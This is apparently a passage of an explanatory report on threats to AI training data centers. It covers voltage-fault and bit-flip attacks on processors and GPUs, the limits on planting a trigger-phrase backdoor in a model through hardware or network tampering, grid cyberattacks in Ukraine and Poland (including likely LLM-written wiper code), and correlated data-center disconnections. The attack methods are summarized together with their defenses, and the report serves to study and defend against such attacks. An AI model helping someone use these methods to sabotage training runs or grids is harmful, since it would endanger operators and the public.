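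Both experiments used models with at most about 1.3 billion weights, and Altenbernd and colleagues introduced errors far more often than they occur naturally. Real errors may also differ from those in the experiments. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to study faults in a GPU of the kind used in practice. It found that single flipped bits were a minority of bit errors, and that faults often changed several bits at once or followed a regular pattern across neighboring results. The bit-flip experiments are therefore a better guide to which calculations are sensitive than to how often a real fault would do damage.

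### Making a processor calculate wrongly on purpose

Each tick of a processor's clock gives signals a fixed time to pass through a chain of transistors, which switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, some signals arrive late, and the processor stores a wrong value and keeps running. Murdock, Van Bulck and colleagues explain in *Plundervolt* that processors therefore adjust voltage and clock speed together. Too much voltage produces excess heat and can destroy the chip.

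*Faults That Fortify* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the probability of an error in a GPU:

*P* ≈ *e*^(−*β*(*V* − *V*min))

*V* is the supply voltage, *V*min is the level near which errors become frequent, and *β* describes how sensitive the chip is to voltage. Each equal step down in voltage multiplies the probability of an error by the same amount. If one small step makes errors ten times as likely, five steps make them 100,000 times as likely. A chip makes occasional errors without failing outright only within a narrow voltage range. A badly adjusted or aging voltage regulator could put a chip in that range by accident, so such errors are poor evidence of an attack.

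Plundervolt, published in December 2019, describes an attack on SGX, a feature of Intel processors that creates a protected area of memory to keep secrets even from the computer's administrator. The attacker must already have administrator rights. Murdock and colleagues lowered the processor's voltage through software, which caused errors inside the protected area. They used those errors to recover cryptographic keys and to create memory faults in programs that had no bugs.

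Three groups of researchers separately reported the problem to Intel within about three months. Intel (2019) gave it a severity score of 7.9 out of 10 and released firmware that blocked this way of changing the voltage. The affected products Intel lists are laptop, desktop and entry-level server processors.

In 2023, Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham showed with PMFault that the fix didn't cover every route to the voltage supply. On a Supermicro server board, they reached the voltage regulator either from the server's operating system or through its management controller. They assumed the attacker had administrator rights on the server but no physical access. Too little voltage again caused errors inside Intel's protected area, and too much permanently destroyed the processor.

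Supermicro responded with new signed firmware for the management controller. Its advisory, *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), lists four product lines as affected. The researchers say Supermicro had told them that one of these, a newer generation, could already block the attack. Owners of the newer boards are safer following the advisory, since installing the update takes little effort even if the boards already block the attack.

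Plundervolt and PMFault attacked a server's main processor. In an AI server, that processor prepares data and starts jobs, while the AI chips do nearly all the training arithmetic. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of published attacks, describes some comparable work on GPUs, in which software pushed a GPU outside its rated voltage and clock speed. One attack it covers reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by an average of 69.1 percent.

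Those attacks affected finished models while they classified images. According to the survey, such attacks require precise control over when and where an error occurs, and a well-trained neural network tolerates most random errors. Cryptography is much easier to attack because one wrong result can reveal part of a key. Nobody has published a comparable voltage attack on a current data center AI chip during a large training run.

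OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium, reports that researchers have also caused GPU memory errors by running specially written programs. It says *GPUHammer* (2025) reduced model accuracy by up to 80 percent, and a 2026 successor, GPUThor, overcame error correction on workstation GPUs.

### Stopping, spoiling or steering a run

Stopping a run is the easiest form of sabotage, because any large enough error will stop it and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Accidental failures stop large runs every day, and PMFault showed that someone with remote access could destroy a server processor. But the operator would notice at once and could normally continue from the last checkpoint on other servers.

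An attacker who wants to slow a run down unnoticed has to be more careful to keep the effect small. Because the chips work in lockstep, a single slow GPU can hold up thousands, and Meta has developed tools to find such machines. Small slowdowns also have innocent causes. During the Llama 3 run, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

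Making the finished model worse is harder still. The errors have to affect what the model learns, which means they must be large enough to survive averaging, but they also have to be small enough not to crash the run or set off an alarm. The failed question-answering model shows that an accidental fault can do this, at least in a short run on one server. There is no public example of anyone doing it deliberately to a large language model through power or network equipment. An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether the sabotage was working. *Faults That Fortify* suggests that the mild random errors caused by slightly low voltage may even make a neural network more robust, in the same way as the random noise engineers sometimes add during training.

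To give a model a chosen behavior, such as obeying a secret phrase, an attacker would need to control the content of the errors, because random errors contain no information about the phrase. The attacker would have to know what particular numbers represented and how changing them would affect the model, and keep the changes consistent over many training steps. At a large site, work moves between servers as machines fail. Later training may also undo earlier changes.

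An attacker could alter data more precisely through a compromised switch or network card than through a voltage fault, because those devices handle the data directly, but would still need to understand the training run in detail. Network links use error checks that catch most accidental changes but are a weak defense against a device that alters data on purpose. Encryption that also verifies the data is much stronger, provided the compromised device doesn't hold the keys.

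The known way to produce a chosen behavior is to alter the training data. Smith and Ingram cite an experiment in which a model trained on altered pictures mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. An attacker who can change the data does not need to tamper with the voltage regulator. None of the voltage or bit-flip experiments produced a trained language model with behavior the experimenters had chosen in advance.

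### Does Stuxnet show that slow sabotage would work?

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of sabotage disguised as wear. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and security researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet took over industrial controllers and occasionally used the power converters connected to them to change the speed of the plant's centrifuges, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The centrifuges often broke anyway, so additional failures did not immediately look like an attack. Outside analysts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

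Stuxnet is relevant to AI data centers because it did its damage through power electronics, in a plant where equipment failed regularly, and falsified the information that staff relied on. An AI operator could be deceived in the same way if its only readings of a server's voltage and temperature come from a management controller that an intruder has taken over.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to hiding the damage. If sabotage had added 10 percent to the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, there would have been about 42 more over 54 days. If failures were independent, chance alone would typically change the total by about 20 (the square root of 419), so an increase of 42 would be just large enough to look unusual. But real failures come in clusters, as the seven servers in Meta's later job show, which makes the total vary more, so Meta might well have missed the increase.

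But it would have gained the attacker very little. Meta spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so all the interruptions took up less than 10 percent. Increasing that lost time by a tenth would have taken up less than one additional percentage point. To delay the run seriously, an attacker would have had to cause several times the normal number of failures, and engineers would have started looking for a common cause within days.

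Unlike the staff at Natanz, who could not rerun a broken centrifuge, an AI operator can check a calculation by repeating it on another machine and comparing the answers. Staff can also move a job to different servers to see whether the problem follows it.

Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably tested their attack on similar centrifuges. An attacker on a frontier site would need comparable knowledge of a cluster that its owner upgrades and reconfigures much more often. Stuxnet is good evidence that a leading state would work for years on this kind of sabotage and that false readings can delay discovery, but little evidence that anyone could change what a model learns without being noticed.

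### How operators detect wrong calculations

The first defense is error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with each block of data. The most common type can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but it may miss three or more. It also can't catch a result that the chip calculated incorrectly before storing it, an error that too low a voltage can cause.

Engineers can also add checks to the arithmetic. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If a program adds an extra row containing the sum of each column, that row should still hold the column sums after the multiplication. The method doesn't extend easily to the other operations in a model. Ma and colleagues tried it on their faulty servers and found that it didn't detect errors reliably.

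Xia and colleagues propose protecting only the most sensitive calculations, by repeating some and monitoring others. In tests on two small models, this kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be roughly equivalent to losing 1,650 to 6,760 of them, which is a lot of capacity to lose for protection against rare errors.

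The most reliable check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. This works only if the software gives exactly the same answer every time on healthy hardware. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared short numerical summaries from each chip to find the one that differed. It identified faulty chips within a few minutes, whereas in earlier large runs this could take many hours. About 94 percent of the repeats were false alarms, but repeating one step in 400 takes little extra computation.

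This system repeats a step only when something looks suspicious, so it can miss faults like those in several of the servers in the 2025 experiment, which corrupted the weights while the loss looked normal. A chip with a consistent fault can also give the same wrong answer twice, so the comparison should involve a different chip.

Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a spare group of servers that repeats a different group's work at each step, whether or not anything looks wrong. This would catch errors that leave no trace in the loss, though detection could be slow. With one spare group for every 1,000 working groups, the spare would check each group once every 1,000 steps. If a faulty group made an error in 1 percent of its steps, the spare would need an average of 100 checks, or 100,000 steps, to catch one. At 20 seconds per step, that is 23 days. Ten spare groups would reduce this to a little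 over two days.

Operators also test servers outside training. Meta runs the same short training job on individual servers and looks for any that produce a different checkpoint. To get identical results, engineers must turn off some of the features that make training fast, so the test doesn't exactly reproduce normal conditions. Meta (2025) reports that its maintenance tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its servers and acknowledges that this may be too slow. A server that developed a fault just after its test could take part in an entire 54-day run, the length of the period covered by the Llama 3 record, before its next test.

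Monitoring the training loss adds almost no overhead and catches sudden, severe damage. But it misses gradual drift and produces false alarms, because the loss can jump for reasons unrelated to hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues found that other measurements were more informative, especially sudden jumps in the size of the gradient. In their small models, repeating the most recent step after such a warning usually prevented lasting damage.

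If a corrupted update has entered the weights, the operator can return to a checkpoint saved before the corruption. An operator who discovers the error two weeks later could lose two weeks of training on the whole cluster, and one who had kept only the last few days of checkpoints would have no clean copy. Keeping some older checkpoints in separate storage is inexpensive compared with repeating the run.

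Engineers designed nearly all these methods for accidental faults, which affect machines more or less independently. Tampering could affect many machines in the same way, so two servers with the same altered part might produce the same wrong answer. Comparing results from different manufacturers' chips would help, but different chips round numbers slightly differently. Engineers would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a small error could pass within that margin.

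## What have cyberattacks on power grids achieved?

Cyberattacks have caused at least three documented public power outages, all in Ukraine. The two outages whose length is public lasted six hours or less. In Poland in December 2025, hackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant, but customers kept their electricity and heat. The devices that staff use to monitor and control the grid took the longest to restore. None of these attacks is publicly reported to have interrupted a data center that trains frontier models.

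### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On December 23, 2015, hackers used stolen logins to enter the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid* says around 230,000 people, but the figure usually refers to customers, and one customer can be a whole household.

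US government investigators who interviewed the companies' staff reported that the attackers had also remotely switched off the uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) for some of the companies' own servers. Operators therefore had to deal with failing computers while they tried to restore customers' electricity. These UPSs supported control center equipment, not an AI data center.

Staff ended the outage by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The control systems took much longer to recover, because the attackers had ruined the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. Two months later, all three companies were still working under restrictions.

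A year after the first attack, on December 17, 2016, hackers cut off about 200 MW in Kyiv, roughly a fifth of the city's nighttime demand, for a little over an hour. They targeted a single transmission substation, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. The lost power was about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw. Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would be physically damaged when staff restored the power, but that part of the attack failed.

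In April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped an attack on another energy company before it caused an outage. An attack that October did cause an outage, during a wave of missile strikes. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the cyberattack and the strikes as coordinated. Mandiant, which investigated the attack, was more cautious. It found that the hackers might have been ready up to three weeks earlier, which suggests they were waiting for a particular moment. Nobody has published how many customers lost power or for how long. The missiles did far more damage, and President Zelensky said on October 18 that eight days of strikes had destroyed 30 percent of Ukraine's power stations.

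*DynoWiper update*, by the Slovak security company ESET, attributes the 2015 and 2016 outages and the failed April 2022 attack to Sandworm, a hacking group commonly identified as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Mandiant blamed the same group for the October attack.

### Poland, December 29, 2025

On one day in December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, hackers attacked wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. It was the first cyberattack on the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents.

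At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid. Nobody normally works at these substations, so the distribution company supervises them remotely. The attackers entered through firewalls that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them.

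Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers damaged controllers by corrupting their firmware or deleting their files, and in two cases they also disabled protective relays. They automated at least part of the attack with scripts and changed the settings of communication equipment to slow repairs. They didn't need hidden radios like the ones officials alleged were in Chinese inverters.

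The distribution companies could no longer communicate with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating power. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, though losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilized the Polish grid. Dragos, which helped with the response, thinks a larger effect would have required deeper knowledge of individual sites or similar access to many more.

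Small differences in how companies had set up their equipment affected how much damage the attack did. Some of the controllers could check firmware signatures, but nobody had turned the check on, and a known flaw could have defeated it anyway. At sites where the computer that displays the substation's status had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it, and the computer survived.

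The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity in its network had begun in March 2025, and intruders had stolen passwords and information about its industrial systems. On December 29 the attackers tried to run a wiper, malware that destroys files, on the plant's computers, but security software blocked it. ESET, which makes that software, reports that the attackers modified the wiper twice that day and tried again, apparently without success. The wiper had no functions aimed at industrial equipment, so it might not have interrupted the heat supply even if it had run.

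### The second heat plant

CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at around 7 a.m. on December 29. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day.

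CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers had reached the heat plant from a wind farm, through a private cellular network that a distribution company used to communicate with equipment at both sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other, and a controller at the heat plant still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a network to reach industrial equipment. It found that these settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread elsewhere.

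The attackers explored the plant's network for a week, starting on December 18. On the 29th they stopped the controllers that ran the turbine and the water treatment system, then locked them with new passwords. Staff began restoring the equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still active in the network, and the attackers remained active until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs. The plant was down only briefly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

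Resetting the controllers also erased their logs. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because a router at the wind farm ran older software that kept its log through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The attackers had damaged the controller they entered through so badly that staff couldn't restart it.

Some politicians have described the danger more strongly than the technical reports support. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, published in July 2026, states that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. A senior Polish minister had earlier said that it came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost as many. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in January that the system was never at risk, and CERT Polska's analysis of the wind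 and solar farms supports him. The half-million figure matches the number of heat customers at the larger plant, so some officials may have confused a possible loss of heat with one of electricity. In a snowstorm, a long loss of heat could still be more dangerous than a short power cut.

### Which Russian agency was responsible?

Everyone who has published an attribution blames Russia, but they disagree about which intelligence agency carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind it overlapped with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News says the group is linked to Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. ESET instead attributes the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, and so to the GRU. Dragos has moderate confidence that the attack was carried out by a group it calls ELECTRUM,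 which overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska and ESET rely on different evidence. CERT Polska traced the equipment the attackers used to get in, steal data and launch the wiper. It judged the wiper's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools too weak to identify its author. ESET compared the malware and how the attackers spread it, but couldn't see how they first got into the network. Both could be right if one group broke in and another carried out the sabotage. ESET saw a similar handover to Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025.

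In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Center 16. Their statements contain no technical evidence, though the governments may have intelligence they can't publish. CERT Polska didn't attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the statement from the EU's diplomatic service, accuses Center 16 of sabotaging "combined heating and power plants." The plural may include the smaller plant, whose case was not yet public, or the wording may just be loose.

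If Center 16 was responsible, this was the first publicly described destructive attack by a group known for spying on energy companies. A data center operator that finds such a group in its power controls therefore can't assume the group is only spying.

### Caracas and the Iberian blackout

Parts of Caracas lost power on January 3, 2026, during the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise," and the top US general listed Cyber Command among the organizations that supported the raid. Five days later, Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation.

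Evidence of physical damage has made that explanation less certain. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, showing bullet holes, destroyed equipment and, at one substation, fire. Experts who reviewed the material said this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan digital rights advocate told CyberScoop that only a few areas lost power, each for a couple of hours, which experts considered consistent with a physical attack. The duration is weak evidence either way, because the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine also caused outages lasting several hours.

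US officials have since confirmed that cyber operations played a role in the raid, but not that they played one in the power cuts. General Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the mission, but did not mention the grid in that passage (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Matishak reported that the CIA's deputy director credited cyber operations with helping to locate Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). RUSI also suggests that graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment, may have cut the power. It points out that a military force already carrying out an attack can cut power more reliably with bombs than with malware.

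Maduro had already accused the United States of a cyberattack in 2019, when a blackout hit at least 18 Venezuelan states. Most experts instead blamed the blackout on years of neglect and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, also raised suspicion of a cyberattack. It left nearly 60 million people without electricity, and full restoration took about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A Spanish court opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, but in June 2025 the Spanish government reported that its investigation had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

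ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel concluded that several technical problems had combined, including oscillations, poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. When voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage. This raised the voltage further and caused more of them to disconnect.

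The accidental Iberian blackout affected far more people than any known cyberattack on a grid. It affected about 100 times as many as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, assuming each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers represented 2.5 people. The blackout shows that a large grid can collapse within seconds when its protective systems respond badly to one another. An attacker might try to start such a cascade, but would need to know when the grid was vulnerable and how it would react, and even the engineers who ran the Iberian grid didn't foresee its collapse.

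### Short outages and longer repairs

The table compares the effect on electricity supply with the damage to control equipment.

| Attack | Target | Loss of supply | Damage to control equipment | Blamed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control centers of three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers, up to 6 hours | Restrictions two months later | Sandworm |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | One transmission substation | About 200 MW, just over an hour | Attempt to disable protective relays failed | Sandworm |
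| Ukraine, October 2022 | Substation controls | Size and duration not public | Wiper damaged office computers | Sandworm |
| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms | None | Controllers damaged, repair time not public | FSB Center 16 or Sandworm |
| Poland, December 2025 | Smaller heat and power plant | None for customers | Main controllers restored from backups, one controller beyond repair | No one named by CERT Polska |

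The outages were short because the attackers mostly opened breakers or stopped controllers without destroying heavy equipment. Staff can close an undamaged breaker by hand, and they can get a controller working within hours by reloading its saved program. A destroyed transformer would take much longer to replace, but no publicly known cyberattack on a grid has destroyed one.

Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that a cyberattack "is reversible, so it's temporary." That fits the outages, but not all of the equipment damage. A controller with ruined firmware may need replacing, and until then workers have to do on site what they used to do remotely.

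Manual operation helped in Ukraine partly because staff still knew how to run substations by hand. A newer grid with more automation and fewer field workers might recover more slowly. There are also few cases, and they show only what states have chosen to do. Rudd says that Chinese hackers are trying to get into critical US infrastructure to be able to attack it in a crisis. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*. Restraint, as well as technical difficulty, may therefore help explain why outages have not lasted longer.

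### What carries over to an AI campus

An outage like those in Ukraine would delay a training run only slightly. Six hours is less than half a percent of a 54-day run, and 17 hours is 1.3 percent, not counting work lost since the last checkpoint. Batteries and generators could prevent most of that loss if they covered the whole site.

Covering a whole frontier site takes a lot of fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing 1,000 MW for six hours would need:

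1,000,000 kW × 6 hours × 0.25 liters = 1.5 million liters

That is about 50 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters each, and 17 hours would take more than 140. An operator might reasonably choose to protect its storage, cooling and network equipment and let the AI chips stop.

Gas turbines and large batteries reduce a campus's dependence on the grid, but they also make it more like the smaller Polish plant, because the operator now has its own turbine controllers, water or cooling systems and maintenance contractors. When that plant's turbine stopped, its customers still had heat and electricity. A campus that relied on its own turbines, with no grid connection or spare generators, would lose computing capacity at once. If the campus had both turbines and a grid connection, an attacker would have to disrupt both or interfere with the equipment that switches between them.

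The wind farms could keep generating without remote supervision, but an AI data center would have more trouble operating without a view of its power system. A wind turbine has local controls and can continue to feed the grid when its operator loses contact. An AI cluster's power use can change sharply within seconds, and staff or software must keep generation, batteries and cooling in balance. Data centers have already disconnected from the grid by accident during brief disturbances. A campus that could no longer monitor its power system might have to reduce its workload as a precaution, even if nothing else had failed.

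Dragos warns that standard configurations let attackers repeat the same attack at many energy sites. A large data center campus can be vulnerable in the same way, since it may have hundreds of matching UPS units and generators. Recovery is easier on a single site because technicians can walk to the equipment instead of driving between substations, but they benefit fully only if they have spare controllers, clean copies of the controllers' programs and practice in operating the equipment manually.

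The private cellular network in Poland shows the risk of connecting to a network that someone else owns. A campus with its own generation or large batteries may have a communication link to the local grid company. If that link allows devices at different sites to contact one another, a weak password at a wind farm could let an attacker reach the data center's equipment. The smaller plant's first explanation, a contractor's mistake, would also seem plausible at a campus where crews are still adding buildings.

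### AI-assisted attacks

The attackers in Poland probably used AI to write part of their malware. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had likely generated the file-overwriting code in a second wiper, which the attackers ran at the manufacturing company. The code's comments made little sense, and a shortcut apparently meant to make it faster made it much slower. AI's contribution to the attack was small, and CERT Polska doesn't attribute the damage at the wind farms or heat plants to AI.

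The warnings became more serious in late 2026. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

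Nobody has publicly traced a power outage to an AI-assisted attack. But automated tools can search thousands of sites for the weaknesses found in Poland, such as default passwords and remote logins without multi-factor authentication. The need to learn how a particular plant operates has limited what attackers achieve, and AI could speed up that learning. At the smaller Polish plant, the firewall recorded the first failed logins more than a week before the turbine stopped. An attacker who did the same exploration in a few hours would leave staff much less time to notice.

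## Could a data center be cut off through its own power equipment?

A data center's own backup equipment can disconnect it from the grid, and since 2024 this has happened by accident at dozens of sites at once. In the largest event, on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center demand in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid after a routine line fault. The servers seem to have kept running on batteries and generators. To stop them, an attacker would also have to disable the backup. Researchers have published flaws in networked power equipment that could allow this, but no public case involves a frontier AI site. A brief loss of power would set a training run back by about an hour, but replacing a destroyed transformer could take more than two years.

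### How a UPS leaves the grid

A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage for miles around until breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Servers tolerate only brief dips, so a UPS measures the incoming voltage continuously. When the voltage leaves the range the owner has set, the UPS stops drawing on the grid and feeds the servers from its batteries. If the voltage recovers quickly, most battery systems return to the grid automatically. Otherwise the generators start and take over.

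The type of UPS affects how long a site stays disconnected from the grid. Some sites use a UPS with a heavy spinning flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. Staff usually have to reconnect these sites by hand, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. A site that has switched to generators typically can't return to grid power for 20 to 30 minutes, because the engines have a minimum running time.

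Some data centers also count voltage dips, and after several in a short period, the control system moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect it to the grid. This is sensible for a single building, since each dip drains the batteries a little. But when a power line fails, the utility's equipment automatically switches it back on a few times in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, each attempt causes another dip, so the control system can count one broken line as several separate disturbances.

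Two sites with the same settings will disconnect from the grid at the same moment if they experience the same voltage dip, even without communicating. Suppose that 40 sites each have a 10 percent chance of disconnecting during a particular fault. If the sites disconnect independently, about four will do so on average, and there is practically no chance that all 40 will. If they share the same settings and experience the same dip, there is a 10 percent chance that all 40 will disconnect and a 90 percent chance that none will.

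Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services but was giving a personal view, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* how the industry got into this position. Companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, and engineers chose cautious settings because switching to batteries costs almost nothing while losing a rack of servers is expensive. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) points out that owners often keep these settings private and that a firmware update can change them. A grid operator may therefore not know how a site will behave until the next fault.

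### Three accidents in Virginia

On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The utility's equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid, and NERC found that the utility had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW dropped off together partway through the dips and stayed off the grid for hours, mostly because the repeated attempts to restore the line set off data center equipment that counts dips.

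A similar event on February 17, 2025 involved about 40 data centers, compared with about 70 in 2024 (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*). PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, estimates that about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid each time. Mike Bryson, a senior PJM executive, told Blunt and Hiller that the company was worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW dropped off at once.

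At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, part of a line on PJM's grid pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts correctly and the fitting had overheated. The line's protection worked as designed, but 2,970 MW of data center demand disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect 67 seconds later. PJM's total load fell 3.8 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation published with preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility.

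The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the net drop of 3,779 MW. Some sites may have returned before the second wave, or the figures may come from different measurements. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within 30 minutes. That was much faster than in 2024, perhaps partly because some owners have since changed their dip-counting settings.

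The grid survived all three events. In July 2026 its frequency rose from the normal 60 Hz to only 60.092 Hz. The same loss would be more dangerous on a smaller grid. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 MW would put its system at risk of failure. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, ERCOT has analyzed 32 events of at least 100 MW since January 2023, but 28 involved cryptocurrency mines and none involved a conventional data center. In Ireland, single events have removed up to 52 percent of the connected data center load.

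Most of the computing in Virginia probably continued on July 22. PJM and Dominion say the sites moved to backup power, and Savalia writes that in such a transfer a facility normally "keeps computing without dropping a transaction." No operator has published a record that would confirm this for every site.

A frontier training site might fare worse if its generators don't power the AI chips. If those chips have only a few minutes of battery power and the site can't return to the grid for half an hour, its training run will stop until the site restarts it. Frontier developers rarely say how much of their computing load has generator backup.

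These accidents are useful natural experiments because nobody was trying to cause them. The sensor company Ting Labs says there is no public sign of malicious activity in the July 2026 event. The accidents are strong evidence that similar settings can make separate companies' sites disconnect together, and that one group of disconnections can trigger another. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, since each began with a physical fault and the backup systems worked as their owners intended.

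Judging from the records, an attacker would probably also have trouble predicting the result. One site had four voltage dips and stayed connected because it counted them differently from its neighbors. Another lost about a fifth of its load in one event and all of it in a later event with a milder dip. Differences in how engineers measured the voltage, or a change in settings between the two events, may explain this.

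Two 2026 papers study deliberate disturbances. In simulations, Yu, Zhen and colleagues (*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*) found that an attacker could destabilize a small private grid by manipulating a data center's demand while tampering with its solar inverters. The attack worked only at certain times, and neither action was enough alone. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (*Rented Oscillations*) examined how customers who rent computing capacity could coordinate their power use to strain the grid. They propose that operators detect such patterns and reschedule jobs so that the power swings cancel out.

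### NERC's seven actions

On May 4, 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, about data centers and other large computing sites. An earlier, milder alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to handle the risk. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan, own and operate the grid.

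| Action | What grid companies should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Data | Collect detailed information about each site, including its UPS settings and on-site generation |
| 2. Studies | Work out how much computing load an area can support and which faults could make many sites leave |
| 3. Changes | Review a site again if it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a different use, such as AI training |
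| 4. Testing | Test new sites before normal operation, if possible at full load and at higher and lower voltages |
| 5. Corrections | Fix problems on the grid side and help customers stay connected during ordinary faults |
| 6. Recording | Install devices that record how a site behaves during a disturbance |
| 7. Communication | Set up direct contact and joint procedures with the people who run the sites |

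Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions. The alert also didn't bind the data centers, which NERC does not yet register or regulate.

None of the seven actions concerns deliberate tampering, but some would help against it. An operator who knows a site's approved settings can compare them with the settings in use after a suspicious event, and a recorder outside the site's control system would still work if an intruder falsified the site's readings. The review of changes is less useful, because the owner has to know about a change and report it. Collecting settings from many sites also creates a sensitive file that grid companies have to protect.

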